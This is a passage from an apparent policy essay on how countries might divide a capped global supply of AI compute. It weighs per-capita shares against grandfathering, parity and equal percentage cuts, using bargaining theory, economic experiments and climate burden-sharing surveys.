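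Only some of these problems come from a lack of conversion capacity. India can't quickly produce more leading researchers or more text in Marathi, but it could lengthen a lease right away. Other Indian companies are short of chips. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reports waits of three to four months, and an executive at the payments company Juspay told reporters that he wished he could spend more on GPUs. That some GPUs sit idle while other companies wait for them suggests that India's trouble is at least partly in matching chips to users.

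The programme could learn more from an experiment, such as offering three-month leases to a random half of new applicants and comparing how much computing each group used. Otherwise, the evidence is limited to usage figures from one country and the opinions of people who have reasons to blame one another.

The programme also has far fewer GPUs than India would get under an equal per-capita split. *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* puts the programme's total at 62,000 in June 2026. Even if each were as powerful as an H100, they would amount to less than 2% of India's share, which is equivalent to 3.56 million H100s.

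### Idle data centres in China

China shows that low use doesn't always mean low conversion capacity. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese news outlets, reported that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. In July, Reuters reported that many data centres were running at 20–30% of capacity and that the government planned a network to sell the surplus. Both figures are rough because they come from industry sources, not a systematic count.

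Yet China has plenty of electricity and some of the world's best AI engineers, and its companies were renting chips abroad because they couldn't get enough good ones at home. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build data centres, often in remote western provinces where power is cheap but distance from users slows responses. They had also built for training just as demand was moving towards running finished models.

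Counting idle chips is a poor measure of how well a country can use compute, because it would wrongly rate China very low. A treaty that adjusted national shares for this ability would need a better measure, and none exists.

### Larger shares for weak converters

The most direct response to Sen's objection is to give Farrow more compute, as the equal-benefit rule does. But this helps only if Farrow can run the extra chips. Suppose its grid can power only 60 units. Equal shares already leave 40 of its 100 units unused, and raising its share to 160 would take 60 units from Elden without increasing the compute Farrow can use.

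Trade causes a different problem. If Farrow can sell permissions to Elden for one unit of benefit each, selling all 160 gives it 160 units of benefit and leaves Elden with 40. Farrow then has four times as much as Elden because of a handicap that no longer matters, since it isn't using the compute itself. Farrow would even lose by improving its grid. If its conversion rate rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the equal-benefit rule would cut its share to 133 units, leaving it 27 fewer to sell. Larger shares for weak converters therefore make sense only where countries can't trade permissions and the weak converters have enough electricity to use more than an equal share.

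### Help with power and skills

Raising Farrow's conversion rate to 0.5 under equal shares would double its benefit from 25 to 50, more than the 40 it gets under the equal-benefit rule. Elden would give up no compute. Elden should prefer this too, as long as it contributes less to Farrow's power stations and universities than the 60 it would lose under the equal-benefit rule.

Power is cheap compared with chips. At $2,000 per kilowatt, a power station large enough for Nigeria's whole entitlement would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion to build, while the chips would cost about $14.5 billion. At a yearly rent of $5,000 per H100-equivalent, renting out the entitlement would bring in $2.9 billion a year, enough to pay for the power station in one year.

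Infrastructure may be easier to build than a skilled workforce or credibility. India generates a lot of cheap solar power, but its grid couldn't carry 11% of the solar electricity available in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*. The loss averaged about 3.7 gigawatts, roughly what India's entire compute entitlement would need at one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, though data centres also need power at night. Foreign donors can pay for a transmission line, but engineers take years to train and may then emigrate, and donors can't easily supply the credibility that Lokshin thinks matters most.

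Many governments can't afford to do much with their share of compute on their own. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that public debt leaves them little room for expensive AI policies. It suggests they improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use existing AI.

### Renting out the entitlement

Farrow could also rent its 100 units to Elden. Each unit is worth 0.25 to Farrow and 1 to Elden, so any price in between makes both better off, if they can value the benefits in money. At a price halfway between, Farrow receives 62.5 and Elden keeps 137.5. If many countries as capable as Elden compete to rent the units, the price rises to 1, and Farrow and Elden each end up with 100. The total benefit is 200, the largest possible, and the two countries share it equally, although no one adjusted their shares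 of compute for conversion capacity.

With diminishing returns, Farrow would keep some of its compute, about 12 units in the square-root example, and rent out the rest. Trade would therefore answer much of Sen's objection. It is also close to Dworkin's idea, in which islanders start with equal purchasing power and end up with different things. Sen could reply that money converts unequally too, because a dollar buys less health care in a place without doctors. Still, Farrow could use the rental income to pay for doctors, which it couldn't do with a permission it left unused.

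Indian officials have agreed to let the programme's GPU suppliers sell computing abroad until demand at home picks up, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*. Rhodium Group expects India's new data centres to serve mainly foreign customers and warns of a backlash from local people who give up land, water and power for few jobs.

Renting out permissions would avoid much of this, because the chips could stay in Elden. It would also avoid most of the distrust in Lokshin's model. An American laboratory that rents computing in Nigeria has to trust Nigeria's power supply, courts and data rules. If it rents only the permission, it has to trust that Nigeria won't rent the same permission to someone else, which a treaty registry could check.

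Renting out compute has the same drawbacks that arise whenever governments hold their citizens' shares. A ruler might keep the rent, and a country that always rents out its compute will never learn to build AI. But a country could rent out only part of its share. Brazil would be entitled to about 520,000 H100-equivalents and could train its own models with fewer than 50,000 GPUs, so it could rent out nine-tenths of its share and still have technological self-determination.

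Poorer countries could start by renting out almost all of their permissions, spend the income on electricity and education, and keep more compute each year as they became able to use it. They would need short leases, because a government that rented out its permissions for twenty years would have little compute left for the engineers it was paying to train.

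## Equal division as a point bargainers settle on

Governments might agree on equal per-capita shares even if nobody could show that the shares were fair or that every country could use its share. They would need some rule for dividing the capped supply, and this one is easy to state and recognise.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) set out the reasoning behind this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked people how they would divide $100 with a partner they couldn't talk to. Each person wrote down a claim. Both would get what they claimed if the two claims totaled $100 or less, and otherwise neither would get anything. Claims of $70 and $30 would have worked as well as $50 and $50, but 36 of 40 people claimed $50.

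Equal division is a focal point because each person expects the other to expect it. Schelling believed that focal points also matter, though less, when people can talk. In most negotiations, a range of deals would be better for both sides than no deal, so each side knows that the other would probably concede a little more. The talks end when they reach a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. A negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can credibly stop there, but if she comes down to 49%, the other side will expect her to keep conceding.

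### Just or merely conspicuous

Schelling's argument doesn't require equal shares to be fair. He considered even the $50 split arbitrary. It looks fair only because nobody knows anything that would make it unfair, such as where the money came from or who needs it more. Splitting the difference with a kidnapper over a ransom is equally simple but isn't fair.

A supporter of per-capita shares might claim that everyone deserves an equal part of the cap, or that governments will converge on equal parts whether or not anyone deserves them. An argument that chip owners have a better claim bears on what people deserve but does little to predict what negotiators will do. Counting how many people choose equal shares is evidence about behavior, but it does little to show what anyone deserves. To test whether people choose an option because it stands out, a researcher can change how a problem looks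 without changing what anyone stands to gain, and see whether their choices change.

Schelling did this informally with a tax problem. Two people who earn $100 and $150 a year owe $25 in tax between them. Each writes down an amount to pay without consulting the other, and if the amounts total less than $25, each has to pay the full $25. The incentives are the same as in dividing a $25 refund, so equal halves should be as obvious as before. But 12 of 16 people divided the bill 10 to 15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people at both income levels went back to equal halves. His samples were tiny, but fairness alone doesn't explain the change well. People looking for the fairest division had no reason to ignore income just because they knew more about the two families.

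The best-known evidence that people like equal splits comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), reports that offers often average 40–50% of the money and that responders often reject offers below 20%. Because responders see the offer before answering and have nothing to guess, a rejection shows that some people will give up money to avoid a deal they resent, not that they use equality to coordinate. In the invented three-country world, similar resentment might lead poor and populous Corvia to refuse a treaty based on grandfathering, even if signing would leave it better off.

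### What each side gets without a deal

A focal point can help only if both sides prefer it to walking away. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out what two bargainers should agree on, given what each would get without a deal. He assumed they are rational and equally skilled, and that each knows what the other wants. He also required that they never settle for a deal when another would be better for both, that bargainers in identical positions get identical results, and that removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two bargainers' gains over no deal.

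Suppose a rich country has a fifth of the people in a two-country world and a populous country has the rest. A treaty would give them 100 units of benefit to divide. Without one, the rich country gets 60 and the populous country gets 10, and they waste the other 30 on racing each other. If x is what the rich country gets under the treaty, its gain is x − 60, and the populous country's gain is (100 − x) − 10, or 90 − x. They should choose the x that maximises

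(x − 60) × (90 − x)

The product of the two countries' gains is largest when the rich country gets 75, halfway between 60 and 90, and the populous one gets 25. Each gains 15, and the product is 225. A split of 80 and 20 would give gains of 20 and 10, with a product of 200.

Dividing the benefits by population would give the rich country 20 units and the populous country 80. The rich country would have 60 without a deal, so it wouldn't sign, however conspicuous the rule was. It would also reject equal halves, since 50 is less than 60. Dividing the 100 units in proportion to what each country has without a deal, much as grandfathering does, would give about 86 and 14, which both would accept. A compromise midway between that division and the per-capita one would give the rich country only 53, which is still less than 60.

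Nash's calculation does not use population. If neither country could get anything without a deal, they would split the supply 50 and 50, not 20 and 80 in proportion to population. Extended to larger groups, his rule gives equal shares per person only if each person bargains separately and would get nothing without a deal. But governments negotiate treaties, and some of them would have a lot even without a deal.

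A shared danger could change that. Suppose that without a deal there is a chance d that both countries lose everything. The rich country's expected payoff without a deal is then only 60 × (1 − d). At a 50% chance of disaster, the no-deal payoffs fall to 30 and 5, and Nash's rule gives 62.5 and 37.5. The rich country would accept the per-capita 20 only if it put the chance of disaster above two-thirds.

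### What bargainers know about each other

In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf published an experiment in which pairs of people bargained over how to split 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ. If the players didn't agree in time, neither got anything. Nash's rule predicts 50 tickets each whatever the prizes are, because each player cares only about the chance of winning their own.

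When the prizes differ, players can split the tickets equally or equalise their average winnings, but not both. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, an equal split of the tickets gives average winnings of $10 and $2.50. For both players to average $4, the player with the larger prize must get 20 tickets and the other 80. Isoni and colleagues report in their review that equal splits of the tickets were particularly common when each player knew only their own prize, while players who both knew both prizes often equalised their average winnings.

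In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) varied what players knew about each other's prizes. Players tended towards equal tickets whenever the one with the smaller prize didn't know the other's prize, and agreements moved towards equal winnings when that player did know it. Some of the effects also depended on common knowledge, meaning that each player knew that the other knew, and so on. In general, players compromised when equal tickets and equal winnings conflicted.

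A unit of compute resembles one of these tickets because countries differ in conversion capacity. A government that knew how much more its rivals got from each unit could ask for a larger amount to compensate. Without a good measure of that difference, it couldn't make the demand precise, which may favor the simpler rule of equal compute. But these experiments tell us little about whether a country with most of the chips would accept either kind of equality, because every player who failed to agree got nothing.

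### How fragile a focal point is

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested how well people coordinate when they disagree slightly about which outcome is best. Two players chose between options labelled X and Y without communicating, and earned money only if they chose the same one. X was the more obvious choice. In some versions both players earned $5 from either option, while in others X paid one player slightly more and Y paid the other slightly more.

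| Payments if the choices match | Players choosing X | Chance that two random players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to make the players do worse than if they had tossed coins. Raising the stakes doesn't seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payments ranging from a tenth to three times the size. Higher stakes helped people coordinate only when the payments were equal.

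The result is evidence against the idea that conspicuousness can overcome large conflicts of interest. But X is only a letter, and a player who gives up ten cents for it gets nothing else. Equal division, unlike X, also appeals to people's sense of fairness, and negotiators can talk to each other.

Focal points did better in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013). Players claimed valuable objects and could use cues that didn't affect the objects' value, such as which ones lay closer to them. These cues were powerful focal points and raised the players' combined earnings. Later results were mixed. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), cues had little effect on coordination when players knew only their own payoffs. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining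 games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025), players claimed nearby discs more often than distant ones, but those whom the layout favoured sometimes didn't take advantage of it.

Dividing a capped supply of compute is more like claiming objects from a stock than choosing between two letters, so the 2013 experiment may be the better guide. But if people use nearness to decide who gets what, the obvious way to divide the world's chips is for each country to keep those on its territory.

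### Claims that people bring with them

A cap on compute might leave less than countries already use, as it does in Arden, Brask and Corvia. Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, studied bargaining in which people's claims add up to more than there is to divide, as when a firm promises its partners bonuses and then loses money. These earlier claims strongly affected the players' opening offers, how long they bargained, how much they conceded and whether they agreed. Arden's negotiators would probably arrive thinking of their country's present 8.0 units as theirs, even though the treaty allowed only 5.0 worldwide.

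Judith Mehta and colleagues found a weaker effect of prior holdings in a 1992 experiment, which Isoni and colleagues describe. Two players each received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10 together and nothing separately, so a player with one ace and a player with three had to pool their cards and divide the money. Each wrote down a demand without talking to the other, and they got the money only if the demands totalled £10 or less.

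When both players had two aces, 95% of them asked for £5. When the aces were split unequally, 48% of players with one ace and 52% of those with three asked for £5. A third of the players with one ace asked for £2.50, in line with what they had contributed. Surprisingly, only 12% of the players with three aces asked for £7.50, though another 24% asked for £6. Even so, if these players were paired at random, at least 17% of the pairs would demand more than £10 in total and get nothing.

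The United States resembles the player with three aces, but its compute is worth a great deal even without other countries', so its negotiators would have much less reason to make modest demands.

### Unequal players and a shared disaster

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran an experiment closer to the problem a compute treaty would try to solve. They put 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of six. Each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, there was a 50% chance that the whole group would lose everything.

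A computer set each player's payments in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, half the players paid €4 a round and the others paid nothing, which left three "poor" players with €28 each and three "rich" players with €40 each. In some of the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay.

| Groups that reached the target | Without announcements | With announcements |
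|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made cooperation harder and communication easier, but there were few groups. If inequality made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 5 and 2 would turn up about one time in six. If announcements made no difference, a gap in their favour as large as the one between 2 and 6 would turn up about one time in twelve.

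In the unequal groups, if every player paid €2 in each remaining round, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14. If nobody paid, the rich would finish with €20 on average and the poor with €14. Equal payments from then on would give the poor players no more than they could expect from paying nothing. Nash's rule would split the gain, leaving each rich player with €23 and each poor one with €17.

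In the groups that succeeded, the rich paid enough extra that everyone contributed about €20 over the whole game and kept about €20. That was no more than the rich could have expected from paying nothing and taking the risk, but they now got it for certain. Equality appears to have led these groups away from Nash's result, to the least that the rich had reason to accept. In groups that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 each on average and the poor €18.17.

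Rich players in successful groups also paid more at the start, averaging €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that rich countries should take the lead early. However, the experiment did not randomly assign generosity, so the successful groups may have contained more cooperative people from the start. Players' ideas of fairness also followed their interests. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more.

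A later experiment, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, gives less reason to count on generosity. It had 54 groups of six, some with unequal starting money, according to European Scientist's *Do wealthy people contribute less to the fight against climate change*. The poorer participants contributed more than their share, and about 80% of the richest behaved selfishly.

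Rich players in the Magdeburg experiment had only 1.4 times as much money as poor ones when they took over from the computer. The United States has about 17 times as much compute as an equal per-capita division would give it, so it would have to give up much more to reach equality.

### Several kinds of equality

Negotiators who wanted to divide a cap equally would still have to decide what to make equal. The table shows what three countries would get under five versions of equal division if governments capped the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents, half its current size. Quantities are in millions.

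| Rule | United States | China | India | Danger at which the US would sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present stock | 14.4 | 2.0 | 0.32 | – |
| Equal per person | 0.42 | 1.72 | 1.78 | 97% |
| Equal per state | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | over 99% |
| US–China parity | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.16 | 72% |
| Equal percentage cuts | 7.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 50% |
| Equal amounts cut | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 31% |

The row for equal shares per state shows the cap divided evenly among the 193 members of the United Nations. Under parity, the United States and China halve their combined stock and divide it evenly, while every other country halves its own. Under the last rule, every country gives up the same number of chips, 4.4 million, or all of its chips if it has fewer. No other country has that many, so the United States ends up with the entire cap.

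The final column assumes that without a treaty there is some chance of losing everything, that the treaty removes this danger completely, that a country's benefit is proportional to its compute, and that nobody trades permissions. Under these assumptions, the United States would sign only if the chance of disaster were greater than the fraction of its compute it had to give up. If benefit instead grows with the square root of compute, this threshold falls to 83% for equal shares per person and 29% for equal percentage cuts.

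Trade would make the per-capita rule easier to accept, because the United States could buy enough permissions to get back to the 7.2 million H100-equivalents it would keep under equal percentage cuts. It would then have to decide whether avoiding the danger was worth giving up half its chips and paying for the extra permissions. A per-capita division of permissions is therefore milder than the division of 20 and 80 in the Nash example, which shared out every benefit of the deal by population. But American negotiators would still compare it with equal percentage cuts, under which the United States would give up the same number of chips and pay nothing.

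They could also argue that equal percentage cuts are the more obvious rule. In another of Schelling's problems, one person holds a sheet of paper marked with an X and the other holds a blank sheet. Each can add or erase an X without knowing what the other will do. They win money only if exactly one sheet ends up with an X, in which case its holder gets $3 and the other person gets $2. Of 22 people with the X, 18 left it alone, and 14 of the 19 with blank sheets left them blank, although this meant accepting the smaller prize. Schelling attributed this to the status quo being more obvious than any change from it.

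Equal percentage cuts start from the status quo and keep every country's position relative to the others. Preparing for a treaty could also draw governments' attention to such cuts. Schelling thought that the figures in front of a committee affect which division its members see as natural. Governments negotiating a compute cap would first need to count each country's chips, so they would have a list of holdings before anyone proposed dividing compute by population.

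Parity would be the most obvious choice if the United States and China bargained alone, as they would at first under MIRI's proposed agreement. Together they have 82% of the world's compute, and the START treaty's equal ceilings on warheads are a precedent. But the two sides in that treaty already had arsenals of similar size, whereas parity in compute would let China double its stock and require the United States to give up more than two-thirds of its own.

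Population would become more prominent if many countries took part, especially if the agreement needed India's signature. Schelling observed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in equal shares, or in shares proportional to something simple such as population or national income. India gains chips under the per-capita rule and loses them under every other rule in the table, so its negotiators would have good reason to keep mentioning population. China might support India if it couldn't get parity, because it would lose 14% of its chips under the per-capita rule but half under equal percentage cuts.

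Schelling suggests that a party who dislikes the obvious outcome can introduce extra facts until it no longer stands out, as happened when he added family size to the tax problem. American negotiators opposed to equal division could bring up electricity supply, research staff or safety records. If the talks came down to two rival rules, negotiators might choose the midpoint. Halfway between equal shares per person and equal percentage cuts, the United States would get 3.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as under parity.

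### From students to governments

The players in most of these experiments couldn't talk freely and bargained over small sums, often with strangers. Negotiators have years to explain themselves, and can offer money or trade concessions to a country that dislikes its share. This should help them avoid the failures in Crawford and colleagues' experiment, where two people lost money because they guessed differently. They also have less need for a focal point, since they can work out a complicated deal and write it down.

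Governments also have problems that the students didn't. A government may need its parliament to approve a deal, while a student could accept £5 without anyone's approval. Nearly 200 governments can also form coalitions against one another, which two players can't do. Most of the experiments end once the players agree, but members of a treaty could cheat for years afterwards. Tavoni and colleagues warn against applying their results too directly to climate change, partly because their players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. The same caution applies to training compute, because nobody knows how much of it is safe.

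None of these experiments gave one negotiator more people to represent than another, so none tested the per-capita rule. A researcher could test it by having one player bargain for a group of two and another for a group of eight, with 100 units to divide. If the players had nothing to fall back on, they might well choose 20 and 80, which would give each person the same amount. The researcher could then raise what the smaller group would get without a deal, from nothing to 60 units, and see when its negotiator stopped accepting 20. Letting the players talk, and requiring each group to vote on a deal before it took effect, would make the experiment a little more like a treaty negotiation.

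## What negotiators and the public say about equal shares

Students who bargain over lottery tickets don't represent countries, but researchers have also surveyed people who work on climate policy and tens of thousands of ordinary citizens about how countries should share the burden of cutting emissions. Equal shares per person do very well in some of these surveys and come last in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether respondents must choose between rules and whether they can see the costs.

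### People who work on climate policy

In 2004 a group of economists emailed a questionnaire to about 1,500 people involved in international climate policy, using addresses from United Nations documents, and 230 replied. A little over a third of the respondents lived in the European Union and about as many in developing countries, but only around ten lived in the United States and two in Russia.

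The questionnaire described equal per-capita shares, equal percentage cuts, and two rules for dividing the cost of the cuts, one in proportion to emissions ("polluter pays") and the other in proportion to national income ("ability to pay").

Lange, Vogt and Ziegler (2006), in *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy*, analysed the respondents' own preferences. The most widely accepted principles were that polluters should pay and that poor countries should be excused. Respondents from richer countries were less keen on making countries pay according to their emissions or income, which fits their national interest. But they were keener than others on equal per-capita shares in the long run, even though their countries would generally lose. Perhaps people find a distant commitment easier to support, which would help Aubrey Meyer's plan to move to equal shares gradually.

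*On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) used another part of the questionnaire, which asked how strongly each of the main parties to the talks would support each rule. The table gives the percentage of respondents who expected high or very high support.

| Rule | European Union | Developing countries, including China | United States |
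|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Equal percentage cuts | 51% | 29% | 61% |
| Polluter pays | 78% | 61% | 41% |
| Ability to pay | 56% | 66% | 30% |

Lange and colleagues then used an energy model to estimate what each rule would cost each party in 2020. Equal per-capita shares would be the most expensive rule for the EU, the United States and Russia and the cheapest for developing countries. Respondents generally expected the EU, the United States and Russia to favour the rules that cost them less. For developing countries, Lange and colleagues found no clear link between cost and expected support, possibly because the group included both China and some of the world's poorest countries.

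These answers are opinions about what governments want, not records of what they did. Someone who assumes that governments follow their interests would give much the same answers even if governments didn't. The comparison also covers only four rules for each party, so an apparent effect of cost could easily be due to something else, such as which rules a government had defended in earlier talks.

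Respondents also judged their own side more kindly. Among those from developing countries, 75% thought self-interest was important in the developing countries' position, compared with 97% of those from the EU. Among EU respondents, 52% thought it was important in the EU's position, compared with 71% of those from developing countries. If India proposed dividing compute by population, American negotiators would probably suspect its motives, even if Indian negotiators sincerely believed in the principle.

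### Choosing between rules

In late 2009, Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 909 Americans and 1,264 people in four Chinese cities for *A Fair Share* (2010). They asked respondents to suppose that countries had agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60%, and then to choose between pairs of options, each combining a rule for sharing the cost with a yearly bill for their own household. Respondents could see how much of the world's cost each rule would place on different groups of countries.

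| Countries pay according to | Such as the US and Canada | Such as Sweden and France | Such as China and South Africa | Such as India and Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 42% | 11% | 40% | 7% |
| Income | 47% | 16% | 29% | 8% |
| Past emissions | 67% | 12% | 18% | 3% |
| Emissions above an equal right per person | 55% | 7% | 38% | 0% |

Americans and Chinese each preferred the rule that cost their own country the least, which was the one based on current emissions for the United States and the one based on past emissions for China. The Chinese liked the current-emissions rule least. The household bill was a separate part of each option, so people seem to have cared about what their country would pay, not just about saving money themselves.

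However, cost to the country doesn't fully explain the American results, because the equal-right rule came clearly last even though the rule based on past emissions would have cost the United States more. Respondents had read that countries "have a right to emit an equal amount of emissions per person", so mentioning equality was not enough to make the rule popular.

Swedes apparently ranked the rules against their country's interest. Resources for the Future's *Cross nation consensus on covering costs of changing climate* reports that Swedes and Americans ranked the four rules in the same order, with current emissions first and emissions per person last. Yet countries like Sweden would pay the least under the per-person rule, according to the table.

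People may also agree on a principle because it leaves the difficult details open. For *Citizens’ perceptions of justice in international climate policy*, Schleich, Dütschke and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 3,300 people in China, Germany and the United States. Respondents in all three countries ranked accountability first, followed by ability to pay, equality, and sovereignty, which lets countries keep their present shares of emissions. Accountability means that those who cause the problem should pay, but it doesn't settle whether past emissions count, and Carlsson and colleagues' American and Chinese respondents disagreed about that. Governments could similarly agree on equal shares of compute and then argue about the baseline year.

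### Rating each rule separately

Equal shares did much better in a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) analyses the survey's questions about how to divide a global carbon budget. Respondents rated each rule on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Among those who weren't indifferent, 87% of Americans, 91% of Indians and 96% of Chinese respondents supported shares in proportion to population. The lowest figure in any country was 84%.

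Leaving out indifferent people makes support look higher. They made up between 11% and 48% of respondents, depending on the question and country. If 30% of Americans were indifferent, 87% support among the others would be 61% of the whole sample. Still, more than half of all respondents in every country supported equal shares. The American, French and Danish questionnaires worded the question differently, so comparisons with those countries are less exact.

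Rating each rule separately also lets people support rules that conflict. In China, 86% of those with an opinion also supported shares in proportion to current emissions, as did 77% in India, compared with only 54% in rich countries. India would get far more under equal per-capita shares than under shares based on current emissions, while China, which emits more per person than the world average, would get less. Yet large majorities in both countries supported both rules, so many respondents probably hadn't worked out what each rule would mean for their country. These ratings suggest that people see equal shares as reasonable, but they don't show that people would insist on them over another rule.

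The same survey asked about a global carbon tax that would pay for an equal basic income for everyone. In theory, this would redistribute money the same way as tradeable per-capita quotas, as long as governments pass the proceeds on to their citizens. But this time respondents could see how much their own expenses would rise. Among those with an opinion, support was 49% in the United States and 40% in the United Kingdom, but 88% in India.

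The stated cost may explain the lower support, but people may also prefer quotas to taxes. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, who analysed the survey's questions on national policies, found that support depended on whether people thought a policy would reduce emissions and how they thought it would affect poor households and their own. Videos increased support when they explained how policies worked, but not when they only described the effects of climate change.

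### Do people mean it?

In 2023 Fabre and colleagues asked 8,000 people in five rich countries about a worldwide cap-and-share scheme for emissions, with equal payments to all adults, and told them what it would cost them. Fabre (2023) describes a version in which a typical American would pay $115 a month in higher prices and receive $30, for a net loss of $85. Respondents also took a short quiz on who would gain and lose, and could win gift certificates for correct answers. Support was 54% in the United States, 71% in Germany, 74% in Britain, 80% in France and 81% in Spain.

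Fabre and colleagues used a list experiment to check whether people were only trying to sound generous. They showed respondents a list of policies and asked only how many they supported, so nobody had to reveal a view on any one policy. In the United States, respondents whose list included the climate scheme supported an average of 0.52 more policies than those whose list didn't, which implies that about 52% of people supported the scheme. When asked directly, 54% of the same sample said yes. In Europe, the list experiment implied 72% support, compared with 76% when people were asked directly. Neither gap was statistically significant, though the test could have missed a small exaggeration.

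They also asked whether people would sign a petition for the scheme, and promised to send the results to the office of each country's leader. Support barely changed in the United States and fell by seven points in Europe, to 69%. In another test, respondents chose between imaginary political programmes. Adding the scheme to a progressive candidate's programme raised that programme's support by 11 points in France and had no clear effect in the other countries.

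Arguments against the scheme had a larger effect. Support was 11 points lower among Americans who saw a list of six disadvantages and three advantages before giving their opinion. Asking people to think of their own pros and cons lowered support by seven points. About half of Americans still supported the scheme, but a real campaign would be longer and better funded. In October 2018, polling in Washington State showed a proposed carbon fee ahead. Oil companies spent about $30 million opposing it, and 57% of voters rejected it the next month.

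None of these tests made respondents pay. A list experiment can detect people who hide their real views, but not people who sincerely support a policy and would change their minds when their fuel bills rose. Carlsson and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by warning respondents that people in such surveys often overstate how much they would pay.

The wording may also have raised support. Fabre describes the payments as following from the principle that "each human has an equal right to pollute" and says they would lift the world's poorest people out of extreme poverty, which gives respondents two reasons to say yes. Researchers could measure the effect of these statements by showing them to a random half of respondents and showing the other half only the costs and payments.

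### From emissions to compute

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Someone could hold either view and still want American companies to keep most of the compute allowed under a cap.

The climate results suggest that many people would call equal per-capita shares of compute fair if asked in general terms. American support would probably fall once people saw what their country would have to give up, especially if they could choose equal percentage cuts instead. Indians would have less reason to change their minds, since India would gain under the per-capita rule.

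American households might accept the cost more easily than that of the climate scheme. If the cap were set at the present world stock and the scarcity rent were $5,000 a year per H100-equivalent, the United States would pay other countries about $16 a month per American, less than a fifth of the $85 in Fabre's example. Most people also wouldn't see the cost directly, because AI companies would pay it first.

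But Americans might worry more about who receives the permissions than about the money. China would be entitled to about four times as much compute as the United States, and its government could use it for its armed forces. The climate scheme poses no such threat because it gives each person in a poor country $30 a month.

Giving the permissions to governments could also reduce public support for the scheme. In the 2023 surveys, 45% of respondents wanted their country to increase foreign aid only under certain conditions. Of these, 73% wanted assurance that the money would reach people in need and not be diverted. A compute scheme that paid individuals, or that made governments publish their accounts, might be more popular than one that only gave each government a quota.

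People's reasons for supporting the climate scheme may not apply to compute. When Fabre and colleagues asked an open question about the scheme, about a quarter of the answers mentioned the environment and another quarter its international reach, while only about a tenth mentioned poverty. If people accepted equal payments mainly because they came with action on climate change, support for equal shares of compute would depend on whether people thought the cap made them safer.

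A survey on compute would be more informative if respondents had to choose between rules and could see how much each country would get. Officials could also be asked about mixtures of rules, such as shares based half on population and half on present use. Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2020) designed their survey of climate delegates to allow for such concessions, in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*.

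Even majority support might not be enough in the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. Among Joe Biden's voters, 74% supported the climate scheme, but only 26% of Donald Trump's did. If opinion on compute divided along the same lines, a president who agreed to equal shares would need the votes of many senators whose own voters opposed the policy.

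## What happened when shared goods were divided by formula

Governments have had to divide emission limits, vaccines, satellite positions, money and, briefly, AI chips among countries. They did so by population only once, and that rule covered only a small part of the supply.

### Emissions, from Kyoto to Paris

Governments began negotiating a climate treaty in 1991, the year Agarwal and Narain published their case for equal shares. India pressed for the idea from early on. At the 2002 climate conference in New Delhi, its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, said that equal per-capita rights to global environmental resources were the only norm democracy could support. A few leaders of rich countries supported the idea as a distant goal. President Jacques Chirac of France endorsed convergence of emissions per person in 2000, and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany suggested something similar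 in 2007.

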